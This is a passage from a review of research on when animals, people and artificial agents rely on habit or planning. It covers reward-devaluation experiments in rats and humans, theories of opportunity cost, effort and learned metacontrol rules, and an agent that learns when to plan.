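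In Experiment 1, each period with a lever lasted five minutes. The lean rats pressed significantly less for the food they now disliked than for the other food, while the rich rats pressed about equally for both, as the opportunity-cost view predicts. However, the difference between the groups in the effect of devaluation was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The rich rats had also earned about 1,400 rewards, compared with 470 for the lean rats, so they may have formed a habit simply because they had more practice at earning food.

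Experiment 2 reversed the totals. Each period now ended after a set number of rewards, which took about one minute for the rich rats and 24 minutes for the lean ones. Devaluation reduced pressing overall, with no sign of a difference between the groups. Habit therefore appeared in only one of the four groups:

| Average wait for a reward | About 470 rewards in total | About 1,400 rewards in total |
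|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Sensitive to devaluation | Insensitive |
| 90 seconds | Sensitive to devaluation | Sensitive to devaluation |

The speed-accuracy rule can produce this pattern. Suppose each reward is worth 1 point and planning takes two seconds. A rat that plans then gives up 2/15 = 0.13 points on the rich schedule and 2/90 = 0.02 on the lean one. If the expected benefit of planning is 0.20 points after 470 rewards and 0.05 after 1,400, only rats on the rich schedule with 1,400 rewards should stop planning. The benefits and the planning time are invented, so the example shows that the theory is compatible with the results, not that it would have predicted them.

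The results are harder to explain by repetition alone. The lean rats in Experiment 2 had access to each lever for almost five times as long as the rich rats in Experiment 1. Unless the lean rats pressed far more slowly, they pressed many more times, yet they stayed sensitive to devaluation.

In Experiment 3, each rat was trained on both schedules. The rich lever delivered a pellet every 15 seconds on average, in periods of about a minute, and the lean lever delivered the same kind of pellet every 90 seconds on average, in periods of about 24 minutes. The rats earned a total of 235 pellets from the rich lever and 700 from the lean one. Half of the rats then learned to dislike the pellets.

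These rats pressed both levers less than the others did, and the difference was larger for the rich lever. Yet they also kept up more of their earlier pressing on the rich lever than on the lean one. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both goal-directed control and habit, but they call this speculative. A simpler explanation for the larger difference may be that rats that still liked the pellets also pressed the rich lever more during the test, relative to their earlier rate, which left more room for devaluation to reduce it. Relative to the variation between rats, devaluation had almost the same effect on both levers, accounting for 54 percent of the variance on the rich lever and 56 percent on the lean one.

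### How long is the rat's memory for reward?

Whether these results support the opportunity-cost view depends on the period over which a rat averages its rewards. If the average covers only the last few minutes, the view can't explain the habit in Experiment 1. The devaluation procedure took ten days, and during most of it both groups received one food or the other about once a minute in the test cages, with no levers present. When the test began, an average over a few minutes would have included no rewards from training. Time would have seemed almost worthless to both groups, so both should have planned.

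Averaging reward over whole days doesn't work either, because the rich rats in Experiment 1 and the lean rats in Experiment 2 both earned about 93 rewards per daily session, but only the rich rats formed a habit. The theory works only if rats remember the reward rate they had with a particular lever or in a particular cage, and recall it when they return. This is plausible, but then their estimate of how much reward they lose by planning can also be out of date. No food was available during the test, so a rat that stopped to plan would have lost nothing.

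The cost of planning in Experiment 3 also depends on the length of the memory. If rats averaged over a few seconds, the cost would be about six times as high at the rich lever as at the lean one. If instead their memory faded as slowly as Otto and Daw estimated for people, a reward would lose half its weight in 3.7 minutes. The average would then be about one reward every 53 seconds by the end of a one-minute rich period and one every 90 seconds by the end of a lean period, so the costs would differ by less than a factor of two. The experiment can't show which memory length is right, because the rats earned three times as many rewards from the lean lever, which could also have changed how much they planned.

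### When richer schedules favor planning

An earlier set of experiments found the opposite effect of reward rate. In *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*, Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019) trained rats on a single lever. According to Hu and colleagues, after moderate training the rats were goal-directed if rewards became available every 15 seconds on average, but not if the average was 45 seconds. With extensive training, the rats on the 45-second schedule became goal-directed too.

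On the opportunity-cost view, rats on the leaner schedule would have given up less reward by taking time to plan, so they should have been at least as goal-directed as the other rats from the start. The effect of training is also the reverse of what Adams found. But a rat that has earned few rewards may not yet have learned which food a press produces, and it cannot plan without knowing that. Garr and colleagues' results therefore count more against the assumption that planning gives perfect information than against the idea that planning means giving up more when the reward rate is high.

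This could also reconcile the two sets of experiments. Rats may need a certain number of rewards before they can plan at all, and many more before planning stops being worthwhile. Hu and colleagues point out that their rats in the lean condition might have been insensitive to devaluation if they had been tested after fewer rewards.

### The correlation between pressing and reward

In Dickinson's rival theory, which dates from 1985, planning has no cost, and a correlation between the rates of responding and reward keeps behavior goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson turned this theory into a model in which the animal remembers the last 20 samples of its behavior, each 20 seconds long. The animal counts the presses and rewards in each sample and calculates the correlation between the two counts.

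Suppose a well-trained rat with one lever makes 20, 21, 19 and 20 presses in four successive samples and earns 1, 0, 0 and 1 rewards. The correlation between presses and rewards is zero, because the rat now presses so steadily that the small variations don't affect how many rewards it earns. A rat that alternates between two levers might press the left one 20, 0, 20 and 0 times and earn 1, 0, 1 and 0 rewards from it, which gives a correlation of 1. These correlations would explain why long training produces habit and why a choice between levers prevents it.

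The theory also explains an effect of the type of schedule. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of earning a reward, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, faster pressing soon stops helping. Perez and Dickinson give a common formula for the reward rate:

Y = B / (tB + a)

Here B is the rate of pressing, t is the average wait before a reward becomes available, and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. With t = 60 seconds and a = 1, a rat that doubles its pressing from 30 to 60 presses per minute increases its rewards only from 0.97 to 0.98 per minute.

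In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules with matched reward rates. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. Because the reward rates were the same, the value of the rats' time can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence that something other than opportunity cost influences habit.

In Perez and Dickinson's model, the two systems don't compete for control. The strength of responding depends on a sum:

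Total strength = I × g + h

Here g is the goal-directed strength, which comes from the correlation, and h is the habit strength, which grows with reward. I is 1 if the animal still wants the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If g is 0.4 and h is 0.3, devaluation reduces the total from 0.7 to 0.3. If long training changes g to 0.1 and h to 0.6, the total still starts at 0.7 but falls only to 0.6. The rat keeps pressing out of habit, without having judged that planning isn't worth the time.

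Direct tests have produced evidence against the theory. Garr and colleagues gave some rats a strong correlation between pressing and reward and others a weak one. Both groups were goal-directed when rewards were relatively frequent and seemed habitual when rewards were less frequent. Bouton's experiments also count against the theory. His rats pressed only during a tone and earned food only then, so they experienced a strong correlation, yet they formed a habit when they earned food during every tone.

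The model's memory, which covers 400 seconds (less than seven minutes), also seems too short to explain the results of Hu and colleagues. The lean rats in Experiment 2 spent about 24 minutes at a time with one lever. For most of that time, the model's memory would contain nothing about the other lever, so alternating between the levers would do little to maintain the correlation. Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory would need a larger memory that can combine separate episodes.

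Alternatively, the delay between a press and its reward may matter more than the correlation. Perez and Dickinson describe experiments by Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) in which a 20-second delay before the food arrived abolished sensitivity to devaluation. The correlation theory can explain this because the delay often puts the press and its reward in different samples. The result is hard to explain by opportunity cost, since waiting longer for food doesn't make a rat's time more valuable.

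Bouton also reviews evidence that habits can be reversed. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make a habitual rat goal-directed again, so the rat must have kept its knowledge of what the lever produces. The surprise only has to make the rat use what it already knows, even if it gives no sign that the food has lost its value.

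## Do people form habits that ignore a changed goal?

It is hard to show in a laboratory that people form habits that survive a change of goal, because most people stop working for a reward as soon as they are told it has become worthless. Rats can't be told this, so an experimenter has to turn them against a food by making them ill or feeding them until they are full.

### Three days of practice

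For years, the only evidence that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation came from a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. Participants in a brain scanner pressed keys in response to abstract images to earn one of two snacks, depending on the image. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Activity in the posterior putamen, a deep brain region that researchers associate with habit, also rose with practice. The result matched Adams's finding in rats, but the two groups had only 16 and 15 members.

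*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to reproduce the effect. The researchers aimed for at least 24 people per group, though eight would have given them an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as it had first appeared. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Extra practice did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that was no longer needed. A second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, a third used a game for points, and the last two repeated the snack task.

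Thirty-three trials is very little practice compared with the hundreds of presses that rats make. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) has the same weakness. It found no effect of a fivefold increase in practice within a single session. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings, while laboratories fit a little practice into a few sessions. This may explain why laboratory habits are weak, but it doesn't explain why three days of training produced a habit in 2009 and has not done so since with the same task. Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment at several sites in 2022, as did Gera and colleagues in a scanner in 2023. In both studies, people reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack by about as much after three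 days of training as after one.

### Fast habits or failed devaluation?

Pool, Gera and their colleagues then looked at individuals and found that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted their pressing. The average drop came from a minority who stopped pressing. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so two more days of training add little.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it, and they could have been collecting it for later or pressing because they were bored. To rule this out, the researchers replaced food with money. They had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which at first were worth the same. One group trained for one day, and the other trained for three days and got six times as much practice. The students then read that one of the two rewards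 would now reduce their earnings, and they continued the task without seeing any rewards.

Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now lost them money, and the amount of training made no significant difference. When the researchers sorted individuals statistically, 36 people fell into a group that adjusted less than the rest. This group included 24 of the 55 people who had trained for one day, but only 12 of the 52 who had trained for three (p = 0.041). If habits had already reached full strength after one day, two more days of training should not have lowered this share. The researchers suspect that longer practice made the message easier to understand.

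People who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant, which suggests that some had misread the message. The rank correlation between adjustment and the difference in ratings was 0.32. In the data of Pool and Gera, a similar measure based on how much people's liking for the snack had dropped gave correlations of 0.20 and 0.28, but the drop in hunger did not predict adjustment. Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained. The sorting also wrongly labeled some people insensitive who never pressed for the devalued reward in the test. They had pressed so little beforehand that stopping hardly changed their score.

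*Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (2026) provides the best evidence for fast habits. In 199 people, patterns of activity in the left posterior putamen during training predicted who would later ignore devaluation. If people were insensitive only because the devaluation had failed, their brain activity during training should not predict it. But people who pay little attention during training to which image earns which snack might have different brain activity and also have trouble later using the information that a snack has lost its value.

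The switch from food to money does not settle the dispute either, partly because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had no comparison group that worked for food. Their message also made pressing harmful, whereas a full stomach only makes it pointless. If people override a habit when the benefit is worth the effort, as Eder and Dignath argued about the bad-tasting lemonade, they should do so more often to avoid a penalty than when they are merely full. So the people who kept pressing for snacks may have still wanted them, or they may have found stopping too much effort, though that second explanation is a little odd because pressing a key takes effort too.

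*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by keeping the reward the same and changing how participants earned it. In training, pressing a key produced coins 60 percent of the time and not pressing produced none. In the test, not pressing produced coins 90 percent of the time, so the best strategy was to stop. In the first of three preregistered experiments, 50 students trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape and six with another. They pressed the key at about 90 percent of opportunities in training, but in the test this fell to 38 percent for the well-practiced shape and 36 percent for the other. The later experiments also found no effect of practice. However, participants still received coins during the test, so they could learn about the change from experience, which a devaluation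 test does not allow.

### Half a second to answer

Habits do appear when people have to answer quickly. In the experiment by Hardwick and colleagues described earlier, long practice made a difference only under time pressure. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern in people who had to switch between two sets of learned behaviors.

Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026) combined time pressure with devaluation in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*. Their participants fed cookies to one of two aliens. The correct alien returned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the other returned a coin worth 5. Over three days of training, some cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as others. The researchers then announced that gold, for example, was worth nothing, which made the coin the better reward for some cookies.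 Extra practice had made people faster and more accurate during training. When they had to switch, they became slower and less accurate than in training, and both changes were larger for the well-practiced cookies.

Time pressure does not always reveal an effect of training. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, had people press a key within 600 milliseconds to collect ice creams from passing vehicles. When an ice cream lost its value, participants often pressed anyway. They did not make more of these errors for vehicles they had seen three times as often, although they rated their responses to those vehicles as more automatic.

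| Experiment | Extra practice | Time to answer | Effect of the extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Millán and colleagues | Three days instead of one | No deadline | No increase in habit |
| Molinero and colleagues | Four times as much | No deadline | No increase in habit |
| Hardwick and colleagues | 4,000 trials instead of about 40 | Varied by the experimenters | More old responses below about 600 ms |
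| *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* | Long instead of moderate | Early and late responses compared | Bias at 0.5 to 1 second, largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds |
| Michiels and colleagues | 3.5 times as much | 500 ms | Slower and less accurate switching |
| Watson and colleagues | Three times as much | 600 ms | Responses felt more automatic, but no more slips |

These results are consistent with the speed-accuracy theory, in which people fall back on habit when time is too valuable to spend on planning, but they do not test the theory's rule for deciding when to plan. The experimenters set the deadlines, so participants had no decision to make about time. Someone who needs 700 milliseconds to work out the new response but has to answer after 400 will use whatever response is ready, even if they place no value on time. The race model of Zhang and colleagues, which assigns no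 value to time, also predicts this.

Researchers could test the rule by removing the deadline and deducting points for the time people take to respond. Suppose an old response now loses 3 points and working out the new one takes an extra half second. At a penalty of 1 point per second, planning loses only half a point and is worthwhile, but at 10 points per second it loses 5 and the old response is better. People who used the old response only when the time penalty was high would be trading accuracy for time.

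In the tests without a deadline, participants had very little to lose by pausing to think. The images in the gold and diamond task stayed on the screen for 20 or 40 seconds, and each second there was a one in ten chance that a reward became available. As far as participants knew, a one-second pause would lose them at most a tenth of a reward, and they could use whatever they worked out for the rest of the test. That loss is too small to explain why anyone kept pressing out of habit, so those who did must have greatly underestimated the benefit of thinking.

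### Is insensitivity a decision not to exert control?

Eder and Dignath's explanation, that people who keep responding are saving effort, doesn't depend on time. *The Decision to Engage Cognitive Control Is Driven by Expected Reward-Value* (2012) supports the general idea. Its participants practiced one response, such as reading a word, for at least 100 trials. They could then choose between this response and one that took more control, such as naming the color of the print. The reward they expected influenced their choice. But the participants knew they were making a choice, and someone acting out of habit may not know this.

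Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Motivational control of habits*, a preregistered brain-imaging study of 41 people. Participants learned which symbols stood for companies trading in each of three invented currencies and, separately, which keys earned each currency. In a first test, seeing a company's symbol made them press the key for its currency more often. A message then announced that one currency had become worthless. The researchers predicted that that currency's symbol would now produce more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, the region supposed to set how much control to exert, because people would have to hold back the response the symbol prompted.

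People adjusted immediately. Before the message, they pressed the key for the devalued currency about ten times on average during the eight seconds a neutral symbol was on the screen. After the message, they pressed it about once. The currency's own symbol no longer reliably increased presses of its key, but the symbols for the other two currencies still increased presses of theirs. Activity in the anterior cingulate fell relative to the neutral symbol, although the researchers had predicted a rise. Eder and colleagues conclude that people did not use control to suppress the response.

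The drop is hard to interpret because the signal changed most in response to the neutral symbol, whose meaning had not changed, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They also acknowledge that holding back may have been effortless. If so, the anterior cingulate would not be expected to become more active, but saving effort also couldn't explain why people fail to hold back in this task. The experiment is evidence against the specific account of how the brain overrides a cue. Like the lemonade experiments, it is weaker evidence about well-practiced habits, because participants had never practiced pressing the keys in response to the symbols.

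Researchers can also test the idea by varying the reward. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) had people play a slot machine with two levers. A symbol showed which lever would produce a casino chip with a house or a face on it, and the chip then paid either 10 or 100 virtual dollars. Each pull cost 5 dollars. In some blocks, the casino stopped paying for one kind of chip. When the symbol indicated a worthless chip, the best response was to pull the other lever, which returned the 5 dollars.

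The 57 people in this analysis pulled the old lever on 10.2 percent of trials with a worthless chip. They also made mistakes on 6.8 percent of trials with a chip that still paid, so devaluation added only about 3.4 percentage points. Whether the worthless chip had once paid 10 or 100 dollars made no significant difference. The cost-benefit theory, which says that people exert more control when more is at stake, does not predict a difference here, because a slip cost 5 dollars whatever the chip used to pay.

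The result is harder to explain if habits store reward values. A response that had earned 100 dollars each time should then have a much higher stored value than one that had earned 10, making it harder to abandon. If habits depend only on repetition, reward size shouldn't matter, because participants practiced both kinds of response equally often. Still, each person had only 16 trials with worthless chips and slipped on fewer than two of them on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

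The trials with chips that still paid are a better test of the cost-benefit theory. After the price of the pull, a correct response earned 95 dollars for a large chip and 5 for a small one, but people made about as many mistakes with large chips as with small ones. In the spaceship experiments, where higher stakes increased planning, a cue showed the stakes on every trial. The slot-machine players had to remember the stakes, and could recall them almost perfectly when asked.

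Correct responses were also about 46 milliseconds slower when the chip was worthless. People saw the symbol for three seconds before they could respond, which should be enough time to work out which lever to pull, so the delay suggests that an old response can interfere even after someone has finished planning. This fits the theories in which habit and goals jointly determine the choice.

### Do people who plan more adjust better?

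If people are insensitive to devaluation because they fail to plan, those with a high planning weight (w) in the two-step task should adjust their choices more after devaluation. Gillan and colleagues found that they do, but they measured planning and sensitivity to devaluation in the same coin games, and anyone who understood the games well would tend to score high on both.

In *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016) gave 28 participants the original two-step task and a separate task in which they learned which key opened each of six boxes. The animal pictured on each lid indicated which other animal was inside. Before each test block, participants saw for five seconds which two of the six contents had become worthless. They then had one second per box to open it or leave it shut, and they opened 16 percent of the boxes with worthless contents.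 In a control test, the researchers crossed out two of the pictures on the lids, so participants didn't have to remember what was inside. They still wrongly responded to 8 percent of those boxes, so roughly half of the slips may have had causes other than ignoring the outcome.

Among the 25 people who had followed the instructions, w and sensitivity to devaluation correlated at 0.29, which was not significant. With so few people, there could be no relationship or a fairly strong one. Sjoerds and colleagues found a clearer correlation (0.43) between sensitivity to devaluation and w multiplied by how consistently a person chose the option with the higher estimated value. But people who scored high on this combined measure mainly opened more of the boxes that were still worth opening (0.48), and did not make significantly fewer slips (−0.12). Better attention or memory could produce this pattern,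 and people with better visual memory did tend to do well on both tasks.

A low w therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular person will keep working for a reward that has lost its value. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) compared six tests of habit, including a two-step task and two devaluation tests, and found no evidence that they measure the same thing. The paper's measure of habit in the two-step task was model-free learning, which Gillan and colleagues had already found didn't predict sensitivity to devaluation, so the result provides little evidence about planning itself. In two new tasks, Nebe and colleagues also found that people came to favor responses they had made often, even when those responses had never earned a reward. Miller and colleagues' repetition theory predicts this.

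### The effect of an announcement

People who adjust as soon as they learn that the goal has changed contradict the speed-accuracy theory only if they had already stopped planning. After three days of training with gold and diamonds, 40 of 52 people clearly adjusted, but they may have been planning all along, because nobody measured whether they were still planning just before they learned of the change. By the end of training, each key had produced roughly 200 rewards, fewer than the 360 or so that can create a habit in rats.

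The effort theory fits the evidence better if people calculate the benefit of control from current rewards, because most should then stop when they learn that pressing loses money. But saving effort would then explain only the minority who keep responding, and there is more direct evidence that some of them misunderstood the change or still wanted the reward. None of these experiments tested whether people who understood the change and kept responding would stop if the penalty were raised, which would help to show whether they were saving effort.

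An announcement may also prompt people to think about what they are doing. If so, these experiments show that people can use news of a changed goal when it arrives, but not that they would think of it later without a reminder. The walker who has just moved house knows the new address, but no message at the corner reminds them of it. Experimenters could imitate this by mentioning the change among other news an hour before the test, then giving no reminder. Some people might know about the change but not think to use it, and so keep pressing until asked what the reward is worth, and then stop.

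## Learned rules for when to plan, and how they transfer

In daily life, nobody announces that a goal has changed, so people need another way to know when to stop and think. They may learn from experience when planning is worthwhile. A metacontrol policy is a learned rule that links features of a situation to an amount of planning. An agent with such a rule doesn't have to estimate the value of planning afresh at each choice. Lieder and colleagues argue that people often have no time to make this estimate, because a habitual response can be over before they have worked out whether to override it. The rule is an approximate solution, learned by trial and error, to the metalevel decision problem, in which each step of thinking is itself a choice.

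A rule that is the best available where the agent learned it can do very badly elsewhere. Suppose planning always takes 1.2 points off the agent's score. In nine choices out of ten, the situation is familiar and planning gains nothing, because the usual action is already the best. In the tenth, the situation is unfamiliar and planning gains 5 points. Now suppose the usual action in the familiar situations becomes worthless, while planning would find an alternative worth 8 points. The table shows each rule's average points per choice, compared with never planning.

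| Rule | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Never plan | 0 | 0 |
| Plan only in unfamiliar situations | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Always plan | −0.7 | 6.5 |

Before the change, an agent does best by planning only in unfamiliar situations. If it keeps following this rule after the change, it loses about 6 points per choice, because the familiar situations look the same as before and it still doesn't plan in them.

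### How people learn how much to plan

He and colleagues compared two explanations of how players in the spider maze learned when clicking was worthwhile. A value-based learner predicts what each click is worth and usually makes the most valuable one. A policy-gradient learner strengthens its tendency to click after good results and weakens it after bad ones, without predicting what each click is worth. In both models, behavior depends on 52 features of the situation, such as how uncertain the hidden rewards are and whether the player has already found a good path. Policy-gradient models gave the best fit for 137 of the 193 players.

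A policy-gradient learner can get stuck. Take a very simple one that either plans or doesn't, and let P be its current probability of planning. The average change in its tendency to plan after each choice is

Average change = α × P × (1 − P) × (net gain from planning)

where α is the learning rate. When P is 0.5, P × (1 − P) is 0.25. If long experience has reduced P to 0.01, the product is about 0.01, so the agent adjusts 25 times more slowly to the same gain. It hardly ever plans, so it hardly ever finds out what planning would have gained. An agent that plans too much at least pays for it every time and can learn from that.

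He and colleagues also considered whether people speed up this learning with an internal reward for useful thoughts. In the A/B example, an agent that finds B is worth 14 would immediately receive an internal reward of 4, because it can now improve on the 10 points it expected from A. It would receive nothing if it found that B is worth 6. The evidence for such a reward is weak. Models with the reward explained people's behavior about as well as models without it, and the best single model included the reward but accounted for only about a quarter of the players.

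A follow-up by He and Lieder, *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023), describes the findings on this question as inconsistent and even contradictory. The stakes experiments also fit a pure policy-gradient account rather poorly. People planned more within seconds of seeing that their points would be multiplied by five. A value-based learner can do this by scaling up its value estimate. A policy-gradient learner has no such estimate, so it would need to have learned beforehand that large numbers call for more thought, which is possible, since people have seen large numbers before.

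Some players adjusted in the wrong direction. Where rewards were small and each click deducted one point, the players whose clicking increased had an average fitted learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted well. The players who clicked more may have overreacted to single results. He and colleagues found this difference in learning rates in only one of their four conditions.

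### Repeating or alternating spaceships

People who have learned a rule for when to plan should carry it into situations that resemble the one where they learned it. Held and colleagues tested this with the redesigned two-step task. Their 140 participants, all psychology students, began with 125 trials. The pair of ships repeated from the previous trial 80 percent of the time for 69 participants and changed 80 percent of the time for the other 71. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair repeated half the time. Nobody told the participants about these frequencies.

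Planning helps mainly when the pair of ships changes, so it should help more when the pairs alternate. In simulations of the first phase, the planning weight w correlated with earnings at 0.17 when pairs mostly alternated, and at 0.04, no better than chance, when they mostly repeated.

In the shared test, w averaged 0.79 in the alternation group and 0.67 in the repetition group (d = 0.4). If w followed a bell curve in both groups, a random member of the alternation group would have a higher w than a random member of the repetition group about 61 percent of the time. The repetition group also tended more to choose the same ship again regardless of reward. Students in that group had seen the same pair about five times in a row on average in the first phase, so they had more opportunity to form the kind of value-free habit that Miller and colleagues describe.

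A simpler analysis, based on how often players returned to a planet after a good or bad surprise, found no reliable difference between the groups. Kool and colleagues had shown that such counts can be misleading, but the evidence still depends on the fitted model. No group saw an even mix from the start, so the alternation may have made people plan more, or the repetition may have made them plan less.

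The students probably did not learn from their scores that planning helped. A correlation of 0.17 means that w accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in earnings, far too little to notice in 125 trials. They may have responded to something more visible, such as the constant change of ships, or the alternation group may have become better at translating between the pairs, so that planning took less effort. But practice doesn't always have this effect. In *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, Grosskurth, Bach and colleagues (2019) trained 20 people on a two-step task in five sessions and found that this balance did not change substantially, although a modest shift could easily go undetected in a group this small.

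### Sensible inference or error?

If planning took less effort for the alternation group, its members were right to plan more. If it was equally hard for everyone, at least one group planned the wrong amount on average, because both faced the same test. But someone with no reason to expect a change can reasonably assume that a task will continue as before.

A rough calculation shows how long that assumption remains reasonable. Suppose an ideal observer in the alternation group knows that the pairs either still alternate 80 percent of the time or now alternate half the time. Each repetition is 2.5 times as likely if the frequency has changed (0.5/0.2), and each alternation is 0.625 times as likely (0.5/0.8), so one of each multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.56. An observer who initially thought a change 100 times less likely than no change would be 95 percent sure of a change after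 about 34 trials, split evenly between repetitions and alternations.

By this standard, the carry-over was sensible for roughly the first quarter of the test and an error after that. Held and colleagues estimated a single w for each person over all 125 trials, so their result doesn't show whether the difference faded. They suggest a longer test, and mention earlier work from their laboratory in which people learned settings like this slowly and perhaps had trouble unlearning them. Any error was probably small, because planning made so little difference to earnings even when the pairs mostly alternated.

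People can start with a stored learning rate, which is how strongly they revise their beliefs after surprising outcomes, and then quickly adjust it. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* found that on the second trial of a block, people's learning rates already differed between environments with different amounts of noise. The rates then fell as the block went on. But *Learning environment-specific learning rates* found only a hint that learning rates carried over to a later test phase, and only in how people learned from disappointing outcomes.

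An old rule is easier to drop when its failures are obvious. Lieder and colleagues simulated an experiment by Lin, Lu and He in which people searched for a letter T that always appeared inside a green circle. When the T began to appear in circles of any color, people were slower to find it outside the green one, but they unlearned their preference for green faster than the model predicted. They could see that the rule had failed each time the T appeared in another circle. Held and colleagues' students got no such signal, because a player who plans too little still wins points.

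Carry-over is harder to defend when the new situation has little in common with the old one. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people learned from the results of their decisions whether to follow moral rules or to weigh costs and benefits. This learning still affected their answers about moral convictions and their donations to charity in a different experiment, on average about two hours later. The results of a few laboratory decisions are weak evidence about whether to support, say, a cancer charity that uses animal research. Still, someone who finds that their own cost–benefit reasoning often goes wrong may have some reason to trust it less everywhere.

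### Too much control

How well a learned rule transfers depends on the features it uses. Bugg, Jacoby and Chanani showed people pictures of animals with animal names printed over them and asked them to name the animal in the picture. The printed name was usually wrong for some species and usually right for others. When people later saw new pictures with wrong names, they answered faster for the species whose names had usually been wrong. Lieder and colleagues' model reproduces this result because it predicts the value of control by adding up what each feature of a situation has been worth in the past.

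Adding up features fails when their combination means something different, as in the Stroop experiment by Bustamante and colleagues, where two signals that each favored naming the color together favored reading the word. No rule that only adds can get this right. Let b be the value of naming the color when neither signal is present, and let x and y be the extra value for a signaling color and a signaling word. The agent names the color if the total is above zero. To choose correctly with one signal or none, it needs

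b < 0, b + x > 0 and b + y > 0

Adding the last two conditions gives 2b + x + y > 0, so b + x + y > −b > 0. An agent that behaves correctly in the other cases must therefore name the color when both signals are present.

The 30 participants improved over 40 trials with both signals, probably because they gradually learned to treat the combination as a separate feature. But they were still making this mistake at the end, even though they saw how many points they had missed after each error. It was a reasonable guess at the start, given what they had learned, but it is hard to call it reasonable after dozens of corrections.

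The habit of exerting control also spread to stimuli that shared no color or word with those on which people had learned it. The original model did not predict this, because naming the color earned points on half of the trials in every group. Bustamante and colleagues could reproduce the result by assuming that people learn a general value of control for a situation faster than they learn the value of particular features. They devised this explanation after seeing the results, and each group had only ten people. They also note that the training, in which a single feature always determined the answer, may have encouraged people to treat features separately.

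None of this involved planning, but a learned rule could lead to too much planning in the same way. Lieder and colleagues give the example of someone who has learned to choose their words carefully on a certain topic. When they receive an email about it, they start writing a perfect reply, even though they have to give a talk in five minutes.

### An artificial agent that learns when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave an artificial agent a learned rule for choosing between reacting and planning. To react, the agent uses four neural networks that turn its current situation directly into an action. These networks learned by imitating a planner on half of the tasks, so they are reliable on those and often poor on the rest. To plan, the agent searches ahead in an accurate model of its environment. It can make a short, medium or long plan (5, 10 or 15 steps in most tasks),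 and it carries out the whole plan before choosing again.

The agent has to reach a goal in as little time as possible. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning takes an extra half unit for each step of the plan:

Time for a plan of k steps = k + 0.5k

A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units. It is worthwhile if the agent would need more than 15 reactive steps to get equally far.

To judge whether its reactions are reliable, the agent calculates an uncertainty score. In tasks with continuous movements, the score is the variance between the movements that the four networks propose. In tasks with a fixed set of actions, the agent averages the probabilities that the networks assign to each action and calculates the entropy of the result:

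u = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, averaged across the networks. If all four networks give left a probability of 1, u is 0. If two give left a probability of 1 and the other two give right a probability of 1, the averages are 0.5 and 0.5, and u is 0.69. But u is also 0.69 if every network gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so in these tasks it reflects uncertainty within the networks as well as disagreement between them.

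The rule for when to plan is itself a neural network, trained by model-free learning. Its inputs are the uncertainty score, the distance to the goal and the agent's previous choice between reacting and planning, for the current decision and the three before it. Labiosa and Hanna deliberately left out the raw state, the full description of the agent's surroundings. Like the reactive networks, a network that relied on the raw state would be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where the agent most needs to know whether to plan. A high uncertainty score can mean much the same thing anywhere. The agent can also calculate the score without search, and the score changes as the reactive networks improve.

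The table gives the average time to complete each task, planning included.

| Task | Learned rule | Best fixed strategy | Always react | Share of choices to react under the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 (medium plans) | 133.0 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 27.2 (medium plans) | 135.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 (long plans) | 132.4 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 (long plans) | 56.2 | 51% |
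| Open navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 (short plans) | 140.8 | 20% |

The learned rule was fastest in all five tasks, though only slightly in two of them. Occasional planning helped greatly in the robot arm task. The agent reacted on 77 percent of its choices, yet an agent that always reacted took more than ten times as long. But the other agents in the comparison never changed strategy. An agent that planned whenever its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold might have done nearly as well as the learned rule.

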